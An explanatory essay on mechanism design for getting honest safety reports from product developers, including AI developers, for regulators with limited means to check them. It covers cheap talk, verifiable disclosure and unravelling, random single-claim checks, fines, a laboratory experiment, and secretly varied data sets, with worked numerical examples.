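# Getting honest safety disclosure from developers when regulators can verify little: random checks and secretly varied requests

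## Why a developer's safety claims may not be believed

Safety regulation depends heavily on information that the regulated firm holds. A drug company sees its trial results before anyone else, and an AI developer runs tests that no outsider watches. Economists call this asymmetric information and study it with sender-receiver games, in which a better-informed sender makes a report and a receiver then makes a decision that affects both. Here the sender is the developer and the receiver is the regulator who decides whether to license the product.

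The developer gains if the regulator believes its safety claims, and it makes more claims than the regulator can check. Simply asking for honest reports does not work, but the regulator may still get them if the developer does not know what the regulator will check or has already found out.

### The licence example

A developer applies for a licence that is worth B = 100 to it whether or not its product is safe. The developer knows whether the product is safe, but the regulator does not. The regulator initially puts the chance that it is safe at 0.7, and grants the licence only if its estimate reaches at least 0.9. (This threshold fits a regulator for whom licensing an unsafe product does nine times as much damage as refusing a safe one.) If the regulator catches the developer in a false claim, the developer pays a fine F. These numbers are illustrative, and neither they nor the arithmetic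 done with them come from any paper.

The regulator uses Bayes' rule to update its belief that a product is safe, comparing how often safe and unsafe products would produce the evidence it sees. For example, 95% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones might pass a test. Among 1,000 applicants, 700 have safe products, of which 665 pass, and 300 have unsafe products, of which 60 pass. A pass raises the regulator's belief to 665/725, or about 0.92, which is enough for a licence, while a failure lowers it to 35/275, or about 0.13.

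A rule like this, which gives the chance of each signal in each state of the world, is called an information structure. Both tests and data sets can be information structures. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) starts from the basic property that the updated belief, averaged over all the signals that might arrive, equals the starting belief. The regulator therefore cannot expect any source of information to raise its belief on average. In the test above, 72.5% of applicants end at about 0.92 and 27.5% at about 0.13, which averages to the starting belief of 0.7.

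An equilibrium is a reporting rule for the developer and a response rule for the regulator, such that neither side would gain by changing its own rule while the other keeps to theirs. The regulator's beliefs must also match how developers actually behave. A report is on-path if some developer makes it in the equilibrium, and the regulator can use Bayes' rule to draw conclusions from it. Any other report is off-path. Applying Bayes' rule to an off-path report would mean dividing by zero, so the modeler has to specify separately what the regulator concludes. In an honest-reporting equilibrium, an off-path report is one that no honest developer could have made, given what the regulator privately knows.

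### Why asking does not work

If the regulator asks "Is it safe?" and cannot check the developer's answer, that answer is cheap talk, a statement that takes no effort to make and proves nothing by itself.

If a regulator licenses every developer who says its product is safe, a developer with an unsafe product gets 100 by saying "safe" and nothing by admitting the truth, so it says "safe". All 1,000 applicants then say "safe", 700 of them truthfully. The claim therefore leaves the regulator's belief that a product is safe at 0.7, and the regulator refuses the licence.

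The regulator could tolerate some lying. If a share x of the unsafe developers say "safe", its belief that a developer who says this is safe is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3x), which stays at 0.9 or above as long as x is no more than 7/27, about 26%. But nothing keeps x that low, because as long as saying "safe" earns a licence, every unsafe developer that tells the truth would gain 100 by lying.

A richer vocabulary, such as a ten-point scale or a long written safety case with no verifiable content, would not help either. The developer wants the licence in every state, so all the messages it uses must give it the same chance of getting one; otherwise it would drop the worse messages. *Robust Communication* (2025) describes this kind of sender as indifferent between all equilibrium messages, with no incentive for honesty. The regulator's beliefs after these messages must also average 0.7, so at least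 one message leaves its belief at 0.7 or lower, and the regulator then refuses the licence. Since every message the developer uses has the same chance of success, none of them can get it the licence. The fine F doesn't change this, because the regulator never checks and so can't catch a false claim.

The 700 developers with safe products bear the loss. They are telling the truth and have no way to show it.

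The licence example is a harsh case for cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the founding model of the field, shows that in equilibrium the sender reports only which range the truth lies in, and that more information gets through when the two sides want similar things. The licence example instead fits the model in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020), where the sender wants the same thing whatever the truth is. Even such a sender can sometimes gain credibility by degrading the information that serves it, but only if the regulator has more options than granting or refusing a licence.

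### Hard evidence and unravelling

A regulator has more reason to believe a developer that can hand over hard evidence, meaning a document or result that could not exist if the claim were false. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, attributes the credibility of such evidence to the fact that the sender, here the developer, can produce it only in certain circumstances. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap-talk models, in which the sender can lie freely, with models of verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie.

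If every safe developer holds such a document, the 700 safe developers produce it, and the regulator concludes that the other 300 are unsafe and decides every licence case correctly. Economists call this full learning, meaning that the regulator ends up knowing everything the developer knows about the matter.

The regulator also learns every developer's quality when there are many levels of quality and most developers would rather say nothing. Suppose the licence is replaced by a permit whose value rises steadily with the regulator's belief that the product is safe. There are five equally common grades of developer, each holding a test report that proves its product's chance of being safe: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 or 0.5. If all stay silent, the regulator believes each product has a 0.7 chance of being safe, so the best grade does better by showing its report. The silent developers then come from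 the other four grades, whose average is 0.65, so the 0.8 grade discloses too. The regulator's belief about silent developers falls to 0.60, then to 0.55 when the 0.7 grade discloses, and finally to 0.50 when the 0.6 grade does, leaving only the worst grade, which gains nothing by disclosing.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this unravelling argument with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. A seller who states that the box contains "at least six" must have exactly six, since with seven he would have said seven and charged more. A seller who states nothing has an empty box. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version for what he calls persuasion games, and gives a firm facing its regulator as one example. His buyer assumes that anything the seller withholds is as bad as it could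 be, so the seller does best to disclose everything.

Milgrom's result requires that, in equilibrium, the buyer acts on any relevant report that arrives. Without this condition, the buyer could decide in advance to ignore all reports. Sellers would then have no reason to make informative ones, and neither side would gain by changing its behavior.

Grossman distinguishes laws against lying from laws that require firms to disclose. His result implies that when proof costs almost nothing, a duty to disclose adds little to a ban on lying, because firms that are forbidden to lie will volunteer the truth.

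### Where unravelling stops

Safety regulators can't generally rely on this result. Milgrom points out that his model takes verification to an extreme, because the buyer can verify both each fact about the product and the statement "I have reported everything I know." A regulator can rarely verify that statement. It can read the test report it is given without being able to tell whether there is a second one.

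*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt their firms' earnings. One answer is that investors cannot be sure the manager has any information. Managers can show good news, but they cannot prove that they have no news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) finds that disclosure is then only partial, since a silent manager might have bad news or no news.

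In the permit example, suppose that only half of the developers have run the test. Those who haven't run it have no report to disclose, and the regulator's belief about them is 0.7. Developers with grades of 0.5 and 0.6 can now stay silent too, because the regulator can't distinguish them from the untested developers. The regulator's belief about a silent developer is then about 0.66, a weighted average of the untested developers and the two concealed grades. This is higher than either concealed grade but lower than 0.7, so developers with a grade of 0.7 or above still do better by disclosing. The regulator therefore sees the three best results but not the two worst, which are the ones a safety regulator most needs.

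Developers disclose more when testing is common. If 90% of developers have run the test, the belief after silence falls to about 0.57 and only those with the worst grade still hide it. Kartik and colleagues prove more generally that a sender discloses more when it is more likely to have information. A regulator can therefore increase disclosure by making a test compulsory and confirming that the developer ran it, even before it reads the result.

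*Not Only What But also When*, a study of voluntary disclosure over time, gives the example of drug companies that receive trial results before the US drug regulator has approved the product and need not publish them promptly. Penalties for concealment encourage disclosure, provided that the concealment is discovered. Kartik and colleagues cite the $70 million fine that the US road-safety regulator imposed on Honda in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over eleven years.

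Unravelling also stops when developers can prove their claims only in part. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of the seller's N facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the k most favourable ones. In a safety setting, this can make the evidence nearly useless. Suppose a developer has run 20 independent tests, and the regulator has time to read three. A safe product passes each test with a probability of 95%, and an unsafe one with a probability of 60%. Practically every unsafe product will pass at least three tests, so if the developer chooses which results to show, three passes leave the regulator's probability that the product is safe at 0.7. Three passes on tests the regulator picked at random would raise it to just over 0.9.

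Sometimes the evidence is too coarse to settle the question. In one of Wu's examples, half of all job applicants are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants. The firm gains 1 from a hire in the right job and loses 2 from any other hire. All applicants prefer the finance job. If they can only make unverifiable claims, the firm rejects everybody. A degree proves that an applicant is skilled but not in which field, so it isn't enough on its own to earn an offer. In the best equilibrium, applicants combine the degree with cheap talk about which job suits them. Every analyst and half the accountants ask for finance, and the firm hires only half of them, while it hires everyone who asks for accounting. The degree screens out the unskilled, but the firm still has to rely on unverifiable claims to tell analysts from accountants.

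Many safety claims are too vague to verify. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world without saying what "best" means. "Our product is safe" has the same defect. When proof costs too much, he concludes, buyers judge all sellers alike, unless a seller can offer a warranty against an event that everyone can observe later, such as a breakdown. Such a warranty is of limited use to a regulator if the harm is irreversible or more than the developer could pay for.

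### What a regulator can keep to itself

Much also depends on who can commit, meaning bind themselves in advance to a rule they may later prefer to break. Kamenica (2019) compares cheap talk and verifiable messages with Bayesian persuasion, a model in which the sender can commit to how its messages will depend on the truth. If the developer in the licence example could commit, it would bind itself to report "safe" whenever the product is safe and in 7/27 of the cases when it is not. After a "safe" report, the regulator would believe the product is safe with probability exactly 0.9. The developer would get its licence about 78% of the time, compared with never under cheap talk.

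For the mechanisms that follow, the regulator's commitment matters more. Suppose it announces that it will inspect some of the developers that claim to be safe. If the threat makes every report honest, the inspections will find nothing, and a regulator short of money will be tempted to skip them. Developers who foresee this have no reason to be honest.

Most regulation falls somewhere between free lying and impossible lying. Kartik lists random audits among the reasons why misreporting has a cost in practice, and a regulator with few resources has an interest in making that cost as high as it can with the few checks it can afford. Secrecy is one way to do it, because a developer that does not know where the regulator can contradict it has to frame every part of its report with that possibility in mind. There are four things the regulator can keep private:

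- which of the developer's claims it will check;
- which data it supplied, when it asks the developer to run an analysis and several versions of the data are in circulation;
- what it has already learned from elsewhere, for instance from a whistleblower or a rival firm;
- how its own test works, so that the developer cannot build a product to pass the test without being safe.

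## Checking one claim chosen at random

*Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) shows that a regulator that can check only one of a developer's claims can sometimes learn the truth about all of them, provided that it chooses the claim at random, with probabilities that depend on what the developer reported.

In Carroll and Egorov's model, a sender knows several of its own qualities and the receiver knows none of them. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then observes one quality exactly. The sender's gain depends only on what the receiver ends up believing. Their example is a job candidate who wants an IT firm to think highly of his combined math and coding skills. The same calculation works for a developer with two safeguards if its permit is worth more when the regulator's estimate of their combined strength is higher.

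### Two safeguards and one check

Suppose the first safeguard has strength x = 0.6 and the second y = 0.2, so the true total is 0.8. The regulator knows only that each strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If it decides in advance to check the first safeguard, it learns the 0.6 and nothing about the second, so its best estimate of the total is 1.1. It does better to let the developer choose which safeguard to check. The developer will pick the stronger one, so the regulator sees 0.6 and also knows that the other is lower. Its best estimate of the total is then 0.9, which is closer to 0.8 but still wrong.

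Carroll and Egorov's method lets the regulator calculate the total strength exactly. The developer reports p = x/(x + y), the first safeguard's share of the total, which here is 0.75. The regulator then randomly checks one safeguard, choosing the first with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25. If it checks the first, it sees 0.6 and infers that the second is a third as strong, or 0.2. If it checks the second, it sees 0.2 and infers that the first is three times as strong, or 0.6, so the total is 0.8 in both cases.

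The developer could lie by naming 0.5, which implies that the two safeguards are equally strong. Half the time the regulator would check the first, see 0.6 and put the total at 1.2. The other half it would check the second, see 0.2 and put the total at 0.4. The average is 0.8, the same as the developer gets by telling the truth.

No other lie does better. If the developer names a share q between 0 and 1, the regulator checks the first safeguard with probability q and arrives at the estimate x/q. It checks the second with probability 1 − q and arrives at y/(1 − q). The expected estimate is therefore x + y whatever q is. Naming a smaller q makes the first check more flattering but rarer in the same proportion. Naming exactly 0 or 1 is worse than the truth, because the regulator then gives the developer no credit for one of its safeguards.

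All this depends on the developer not knowing which safeguard the regulator will check. If it knew the regulator would check the first, it would claim that safeguard made up 0.4 of the total. The regulator would then find 0.6, divide it by 0.4, and estimate the total at 1.5.

The developer in this example neither gains nor loses on average by lying. If it dislikes risk, it has a reason to be honest, because lying swaps a certain 0.8 for a gamble between 1.2 and 0.4. A developer with something to gain from gambling has the opposite incentive, which is the difficulty with licences.

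### How often to check each claim

In a more direct version of the method, the developer reports the strength of every safeguard, and the regulator checks one. If the check contradicts the report, the regulator treats the developer as if all its safeguards had zero strength.

Let a be the list of the developer's true strengths, and V(a) what it gains when the regulator believes a, with V = 0 for a developer that has no working safeguards. Let â be a false report, and pᵢ(â) the probability that the regulator checks safeguard i after receiving it. The lie survives only if the check falls on a safeguard that the developer has reported correctly. Honest reporting therefore requires, for every true list a and every false report â:

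V(a) ≥ [sum of pᵢ(â) over the safeguards where âᵢ = aᵢ] × V(â)

The left side is what the developer gets by being honest. The right side is what it gets if the regulator believes its lie, multiplied by the chance that the regulator believes it.

In the additive case, each safeguard adds its own amount to the payoff regardless of the others, so V(a) = v₁(a₁) + … + vₙ(aₙ). Carroll and Egorov prove that the regulator then learns everything if it checks each safeguard with probability

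pᵢ(a) = vᵢ(aᵢ) / V(a),

in other words, in proportion to what that safeguard contributes to the developer's payoff. They also prove that no other probabilities will do.

The two-safeguard example shows why. A developer with strengths (0.6, 0) gets 0.6 by being honest, and 0.8 if it claims (0.6, 0.2) and isn't caught. To deter it, the regulator must check the second safeguard at least a quarter of the time. A developer with strengths (0, 0.2) gets only 0.2 by being honest, and can also get 0.8 by claiming (0.6, 0.2) if it isn't caught, so the regulator must check the first safeguard at least three-quarters of the time. These two minimums add up to 1. A regulator that divided its checks equally would fail, because it would miss the second developer's lie half the time, giving that developer an average of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

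The probabilities in this scheme depend on the payoff V and not on how common strong or weak safeguards are, so the scheme works even if the regulator's initial beliefs about safeguards are badly mistaken. This is useful for a new technology, when there is no track record for estimating how many products are safe.

The direct version is fragile because a developer that honestly believes a safeguard has strength 0.60 gets nothing if the check finds 0.59. When the developer names only shares, a small error in them leads to a small error in the regulator's estimate. Noise in the check is also a problem. Carroll and Egorov (2017), in the working-paper version of *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, show that with any noise at all, the regulator can't learn everything exactly. When every reading is possible for every developer, no reading can prove that a developer lied. In their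 worked example, however, the regulator's belief gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the noise shrinks. With noise, the regulator checks a safeguard slightly more often if it was more uncertain about that safeguard to begin with.

### Which payoffs allow full learning

Safeguards often don't add up so neatly. A second alarm is worth less if the first already works well, while a lock is worth little without a door. Carroll and Egorov give an exact test for when one check is enough. With two safeguards, full learning is possible if and only if

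V(a) ≤ V(a₁, 0) + V(0, a₂)

for every a, so that the pair is never worth more to the developer than the two safeguards would be worth separately.

With more safeguards, the regulator must also worry about developers that have several of them and lie about the rest. Take any set S of safeguards, and write a|S for a developer whose safeguards in S are as strong as in a and whose others have zero strength. Give each set a weight λ(S) of zero or more, such that for each safeguard the weights of all the sets containing it add up to 1. Full learning is possible if and only if, for every a and every such choice of weights,

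V(a) ≤ sum over all S of λ(S) × V(a|S).

The test considers only developers whose other safeguards are worthless. These developers have the most to gain from the lie, so a regulator that can deter them can deter all the others.

A made-up example shows why the test needs the extra sets. Suppose a permit is worth 60 to a developer with one or two working safeguards and 100 to a developer with three. Three safeguards taken separately are worth 180, which is more than 100, so a comparison with single safeguards finds no problem. But with a weight of 1/2 on each of the three pairs, the right side is only 90. The test fails because a developer with two working safeguards gets 60 by being honest and 100 by successfully claiming a third. To deter this lie, the regulator would have to catch it at least 40% of the time, whichever safeguard is missing. That means checking each of the three with a probability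 of at least 40%, which adds up to at least 120%, but the regulator can check only one.

The test gives results for two broad classes of payoff. A payoff is submodular if each safeguard adds less when the others are stronger, so that the safeguards are substitutes. Full learning is then always possible. The regulator can achieve it by putting the safeguards in any fixed order and checking each with a probability equal to the share of V(a) that it adds to those before it. For example, if either of two safeguards alone is worth 60 and both together are worth 90, the regulator can check the first two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. Any other split that gives each safeguard at least a third would also work.

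Full learning is impossible if the payoff is strictly supermodular, meaning that each safeguard adds more when the others are stronger. In Carroll and Egorov's simplest case, the payoff equals the weaker of two strengths. A developer with strengths (0, 1) gets nothing by being honest, so it will lie if it has any chance of passing for (1, 1). To prevent this, the regulator must check the first safeguard whenever a developer reports (1, 1). But a developer with strengths (1, 0) has the same incentive to lie, so the regulator must also check the second safeguard every time, and it can check only one. If the payoff instead equals the stronger of the two strengths, the regulator only has to check whichever safeguard the developer reports as stronger.

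The developer's payoff has to be submodular, and how the safeguards work technically doesn't determine whether it is. Two safeguards can back each other up and still be complements for the developer if the rules require both.

### Commitment and the treatment of liars

Carroll and Egorov's scheme partly removes the regulator's temptation to skip its checks when it expects honest reports. After the developer reports, the regulator expects to reach the same conclusion whichever safeguard it checks, so it loses nothing by following the lottery and doesn't have to commit to the lottery in advance.

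This argument assumes that checking costs nothing. If each check costs even a little, the regulator has a reason to check in only one of the two versions of the scheme. After a full report that it expects to be true, it has nothing left to learn and would rather save its money. If the developer reports only that the first safeguard accounts for 75% of the total, the regulator can't tell (0.6, 0.2) from (0.06, 0.02) without checking one safeguard, so it has its own reason to check. Carroll and Egorov extend this second version to general submodular payoffs, provided that the payoff is smooth and every safeguard always adds to it.

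So far the regulator has given no credit to any developer it catches in a lie, even if the check found a safeguard of some strength. It can do this if it has committed to refusing liars, and it might also do so if it slightly distrusts its own check. If it has to believe what the check found, the liar keeps some credit. Carroll and Egorov call the requirement to believe the check "trusted verification."

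Full learning is still possible for every submodular payoff and impossible for strictly supermodular ones, but the simple formula for the probabilities no longer works. Suppose the payoff equals the greater of two safeguards' strengths, and a developer with strengths (1, 1) reports (1, 2). Under the formula, the regulator checks each safeguard half the time. If it checks the first, it finds nothing wrong and the developer gets 2. If it checks the second, it discovers the lie but still sees a strength of 1, so the developer gets 1. Lying therefore gives the developer 1.5 on average, compared with 1 for telling the truth. In this example, the regulator can prevent that gain by always checking the safeguard reported as stronger. Carroll and Egorov prove that suitable probabilities exist for all submodular payoffs, but they have no similarly simple formula for them.

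Some payoffs allow full learning only if the regulator can give nothing to a developer caught lying. In an example from the 2017 version, each of two safeguards is absent, moderate or strong. A developer gets 12 if both are strong, 9 if one is strong and the other moderate, and 7 if one is moderate and the other absent. When a developer claims that both are strong, the regulator can check only one, so there is at least one that it checks no more than half the time. If that one is actually moderate and the other is strong, the developer gets 12 at least half the time and 7 otherwise. This averages at least 9.5, more than the 9 it would get by being honest. If the regulator could give it nothing after a failed check, and divided its checks equally, lying would average only 6.

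### Why licences are the hard case

In these examples, a permit's value rises gradually with its strength, but a licence is worth either B = 100 or nothing. This all-or-nothing value is enough to defeat the scheme.

Suppose the developer gets its licence only if every safeguard passes. A developer with all of them gets 100 and a developer with only one gets nothing, so the safeguards are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Carroll and Egorov's test therefore rules out full learning.

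It is also impossible if the total has to reach a threshold. If the two strengths must add up to at least 1, a developer with strengths (0.6, 0.6) qualifies, although neither safeguard would be enough alone, so the test fails again. When developers name shares, one with strengths (0.6, 0.2) should be refused, but it can gain by lying. If it names 0.5 for the first safeguard instead of its true share, 0.75, the regulator estimates its total at 1.2 or 0.4 with equal probability. The average is still correct, but the licence depends on whether the estimate reaches 1, so the lie turns a certain refusal into an even chance of getting the licence.

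The exception is a rule that grants the licence for any one sufficiently strong safeguard, because the regulator can then check just that safeguard. Otherwise, a regulator that can choose the rule has a reason to prefer permits that expand with the demonstrated strength of the safeguards. Carroll and Egorov treat the payoffs as fixed.

### Adding a fine

Carroll and Egorov also assume that the worst a liar can expect is to be treated like the worst possible developer. For a developer seeking a licence, that means being refused. A developer with one failed safeguard would be refused even if it told the truth, so it loses nothing by lying. A fine for lying would leave it worse off if caught than if it had told the truth. The arithmetic that follows is not taken from any paper.

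Suppose a product has n safeguards that either pass or fail, and the developer must claim that all of them pass in order to get the licence. The regulator draws k of them at random, checks each without error, and keeps the draw secret until the developer has made its claims. A developer with one failed safeguard is caught with probability k/n, in which case it loses the licence and pays F. Otherwise it gets B. It gains nothing on average by lying if

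(k/n) × F ≥ (1 − k/n) × B, which is the same as F ≥ (n/k − 1)B.

With ten safeguards and one check, the fine must be at least 9B, or 900 in the licence example. Two checks lower the minimum to 4B, or 400. With five checks, a fine equal to the value of the licence is enough, and with ten the regulator needs no fine.

Developers with more failures are easier to deter because a random check is more likely to find a failure. The table shows the smallest fine that deters a false claim when there are ten safeguards and the licence is worth 100.

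| Failed safeguards | One check | Two checks | Five checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 400 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 165 | 29 |
| 5 | 100 | 29 | under 1 |

A modest fine can therefore stop developers from hiding widespread failures, but stopping them from hiding a single failure takes a much larger fine. How much this difference matters depends on whether one failed safeguard is enough to cause the harm.

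If the law caps the fine at F, the regulator can use the same rule to find the number of checks, k, which must be at least nB/(B + F). With ten safeguards, B = 100 and a maximum fine of 300, this gives 2.5, so the regulator needs three checks.

Random checks deter lying mainly because the developer doesn't know which safeguard will be drawn. If the regulator checked the same safeguard every year, a developer with a failure in any of the other nine could lie about it without risk, however large the fine. Letting the developer choose the safeguard would be just as useless, because it would pick one of the nine that pass.

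Large fines also put honest developers at risk if checks can go wrong. With one check and a fine of 900, an honest developer expects to lose money by applying if the check wrongly contradicts a true claim more than 10% of the time. A regulator with unreliable tests may do better to make more checks and set a lower fine. (The rule also leaves aside what each check costs, and whether a regulator that never finds anything would go on checking.)

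### Licensing without a fine

Some regulators cannot fine a developer enough to deter lying, or cannot fine it at all. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study what a single check can achieve in that case. Their listener must accept or reject a request, and the speaker wants acceptance whatever the truth is. Since nothing deters the speaker from lying, the listener tries to make as few mistakes as possible instead of trying to learn everything.

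Glazer and Rubinstein find a lower limit on these mistakes, which they call the L-principle. Suppose a licence requires two safeguards, and there are three developers: one has both, one has only the first and one has only the second. Under any rule, the probabilities that the regulator decides each of their cases wrongly add up to at least 1. When the developer with both safeguards makes its best claim, the regulator either refuses the licence, which is a mistake, or grants it after seeing at most one safeguard. If the regulator grants it, a developer with only that safeguard could have made the same claim and wrongly got the licence too.

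If the three kinds of developer are equally common, the regulator therefore gets at least a third of its decisions wrong. Glazer and Rubinstein show that no case with two qualities is worse than this. The regulator can always keep its mistakes to a third or less, either by refusing everyone or by checking one quality at random and granting the licence if the claim holds up.

Letting the developer choose which safeguard to show sometimes works better than checking one at random. Suppose a developer has two safeguards, each with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1, and deserves a licence if the strengths total at least 1. A regulator that ignores what the developer says, and grants the licence if the first safeguard has a strength of at least 1/2, is wrong a quarter of the time. Asking the developer to report both strengths and checking one at random is no better. But if the regulator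 grants the licence when the developer can show one safeguard with a strength of at least 2/3, it is wrong only a sixth of the time, and no rule does better.

Randomness helps when there are three pass-or-fail safeguards, all combinations are equally likely, and two passes are required. The regulator asks the developer to name two safeguards that pass, then tosses a coin to choose which one to check. Only developers with exactly one working safeguard can fool the regulator, and they succeed half the time, so 3/16 of its decisions are wrong. Without the coin toss, at least 1/4 would be wrong.

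Glazer and Rubinstein also show that, with two qualities, the listener doesn't have to commit to the best rule in advance. There is always an equilibrium in which the listener still wants to follow that rule after hearing the speaker. In this equilibrium, enough undeserving speakers lie to make the check worth doing, but few enough that passing it is still evidence that a speaker is deserving.

Checking one claim at random helps a regulator less if it fears one kind of mistake more than the other. In the licence example, 700 of 1,000 developers have safe products. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safe product is one with both of two safeguards, and that 150 of the other developers lack only the first and 150 only the second. If everyone claims to have both and the regulator checks one at random, all 700 safe developers pass and so do 150 of the unsafe ones. A pass therefore raises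 the probability that a product is safe from 0.7 to 700/850, or about 0.82. The regulator needs 0.9, so it refuses everybody. Glazer and Rubinstein's method, which allows one mistake to be worse than the other, shows that the regulator has no better rule when licensing an unsafe product is nine times as bad as refusing a safe one. With a fine of at least 100, the rule for two safeguards and one check implies that the 300 unsafe developers would have no reason to lie, and the 700 safe ones could have their licences.

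Even when a regulator can't deter lying, the developer's statements may help it choose what to check. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, consider a seller whose product has N attributes, each good or bad, and a buyer who can check one of them before deciding whether to buy at a fixed price. Unlike Glazer and Rubinstein, they focus mainly on what the seller gains from talking. They describe a family of equilibria, none requiring commitment from either side, in which the seller names the k best attributes without ranking them or saying how good they are. The buyer checks one of these k at random and buys if it is good.

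The seller tells the truth here because its message only affects which attribute the buyer checks, and the seller wants that attribute to be a good one. A product with one good attribute out of three always passes when the seller names its best attribute. It passes half the time when the seller must name two and the buyer checks one of them at random. If the buyer ignored the message and checked one of the three at random, the product would pass only a third of the time.

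The buyer knows that the seller has pointed it towards the best attributes, so a good result is weaker evidence than it would be from an unguided check. Ball and Gao show that each equilibrium exists only within a certain range of prices, and that the range moves up as k increases. For a licence, the price corresponds to the standard that the product has to meet. Suppose each of three safeguards works with probability 1/2, independently, and the regulator grants a licence if it expects the number of working safeguards to reach a certain bar. By Ball and Gao's formula, the developer can point to its single best safeguard if the bar is at most 1.33, and to its best two if the bar is at most 1.67. Above 1.67 the developer gains nothing by talking, although the regulator can still use an unguided check up to a bar of 2. A strict safety regulator is therefore less likely than a buyer to benefit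 from this kind of guidance. Even the buyer may not benefit much, because at the highest price at which each equilibrium exists, it does no better than by checking an attribute at random.

### Who should choose the claim to check

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the listener chooses what to check. In their companion model from 2006, the speaker chooses what to show, and the listener's best result is the same. But both games have many equilibria, some much worse for the listener, so the theory doesn't determine how real people would play them.

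Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested this at the University of Nottingham with 192 students. Each student was either a sender or a receiver for all 30 rounds, and partners were reshuffled every round. In each round, the sender saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and told the receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The receiver saw one of the cards and then accepted or rejected the hand. Half of the students played a version in which the receiver chose which card to see, and the other half played a version in which the sender chose. A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. Senders earned a point (worth £0.50) whenever the receiver accepted, and receivers earned one for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. Both versions used the same deals, so the results are directly comparable.

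In theory, the receiver's best equilibrium is to accept every hand with a card of 7 or more and reject the rest. This gives the right decision for 66 of the 81 possible hands, or about 0.81 points per round.

As expected, senders lied mostly about bad hands. They described good hands truthfully 85% of the time when they chose the card and 92% of the time when the receiver chose it. They described bad hands truthfully only about 20% of the time in either version. When a bad hand contained a high card, they usually told the truth about that card and exaggerated the low one.

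The two versions differed most in which card the receiver saw. Senders who could choose showed their higher card 96% of the time. Receivers who could choose checked the higher claim only 65% of the time, and none did so in every round. But their random checking found a false claim in 30% of cases, compared with less than 4% when the sender chose the card. Receivers nearly always rejected a hand after catching a lie.

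Yet receivers earned almost the same in both versions, averaging 0.767 points per round when the sender chose and 0.782 when the receiver chose, a difference that is not statistically significant. The versions differed in which bad hands receivers accepted. When the sender chose, receivers accepted 68% of bad hands with a high card and 14% of those without one. When the receiver chose, they accepted 44% and 23%. These rates mean that receivers accepted about 28% of all bad hands in both versions, so a regulator that cares mainly about keeping out unsafe products would have had no reason to prefer either.

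Receivers could have earned more by choosing which card to check, but most of the students didn't know how to use the choice. Burdea and colleagues calculated how various strategies would have fared against the senders' actual behavior. A receiver who checked either card at random, and accepted whenever the hand was reported as good and the checked claim was true, would have earned 0.792. One who always checked the higher claim, and accepted only if the claim was true, the card was at least 7 and the hand was reported as good, would have earned 0.848. The higher claim was the better one to check because it was more likely to be false. No strategy based on the sender's message and the check could have earned more than 0.853.

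The game had no fines, and one high card was good evidence of a high total. But if every safeguard must pass, one strong result is weak evidence about the others, and a regulator that let the developer choose which one to check would see only safeguards that work.

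## Secretly varying the data a developer is asked to analyse

A random check is useful when the developer already knows how good its safeguards are. Sometimes the developer still has to find out from material the regulator supplies, such as accident records to analyse or a batch of samples to test. The regulator can then use its control over how the developer learns the truth to get a more honest report.

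Krähmer (2021), in *Information Design and Strategic Communication*, studies a receiver who designs the information structure from which the sender learns. He shows that if she picks the structure at random and keeps her pick secret, she can do almost as well as if she knew the truth, even when the sender's interests are very different from hers. Because she knows which structure she picked, she can check whether the sender's report is consistent with it.

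The regulator prepares several versions of a data set and sets the probability of sending each one. The developer knows the versions and their probabilities. The regulator secretly draws one version and sends it to the developer. The developer analyses it and reports a result, which may be true or false. The regulator never sees the actual result. It knows only which results that version could have produced, and it uses this to judge the report before making its decision.

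### Two data sets

Krähmer illustrates the method with two data sets and two equally likely states, which here stand for a safe and an unsafe product. The regulator sends each data set half the time. Data set A always gives the right answer. Data set B gives the right answer for every safe product, but makes an unsafe one look safe with probability λ = 0.1.

Suppose the developer reports its result as the probability that the product is safe. With data set A, this is 1 if the news is good and 0 if it is bad. With B, bad news also gives 0, but good news gives only 1/1.1, or about 0.91, because some good news is false. The developer can therefore tell which data set it has only if the news is good.

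The regulator can approve the product, refuse it, or take a middle action, such as suspending it and requiring a long series of tests. It prefers the middle action when it can't tell whether the product is safe. Approval is worth 1 to the developer, refusal is worth 0, and the middle action is worth χ = −2.

Among 2,000 developers, 1,000 have unsafe products. Half of these receive data set A, and all 500 get bad news. The other 500 receive B, of whom 450 get bad news and 50 get false good news. So a developer with bad news has data set A with probability 500/950, or about 0.53, and B with probability 0.47. It has two possible lies:

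- It can report 1, which the regulator believes if it sent A. If it sent B, it knows that the report is false and takes the middle action. The developer's average payoff is 0.53 − 2 × 0.47, or about −0.42.
- It can report 0.91, which the regulator believes only if it sent B. This gives the developer 0.47 − 2 × 0.53, or about −0.58.

A developer with bad news gets 0 by telling the truth, so it does better to be honest. A developer with good news gets 1 by being honest and can't do better. The more tempting lie is to report 1, which no longer benefits the developer once 500 + 450χ is zero or less, so χ must be at most about −1.11.

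The regulator makes a mistake only when an unsafe product gets false good news from data set B. This happens to 50 of the 2,000 developers, a probability of λ/4, or 2.5%. The regulator can make λ as small as it likes, but it can't remove the error in this example. If λ were zero, good news would mean 1 in both data sets, and the regulator couldn't catch a false report.

The scheme also depends on bad news looking the same in both data sets. If a developer with bad news could tell that it had received A, it would report 1 and be sure of approval.

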